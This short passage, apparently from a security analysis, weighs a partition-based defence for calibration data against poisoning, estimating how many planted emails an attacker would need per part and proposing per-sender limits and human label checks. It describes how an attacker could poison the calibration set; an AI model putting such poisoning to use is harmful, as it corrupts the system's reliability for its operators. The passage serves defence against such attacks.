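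This defence, which splits the calibration data into parts, was tested on images and has proven guarantees for a limited number of inserted, deleted or relabelled cases. Splitting the data is difficult when attacks are rare, because a 2% budget needs at least 49 attacked fields in every part, or 245 for five parts. An attacker who can send hundreds of emails could also plant cases in all five parts. The defender would still have to restrict who can contribute to the calibration set, for example by limiting cases per sender and having someone check labels before use.
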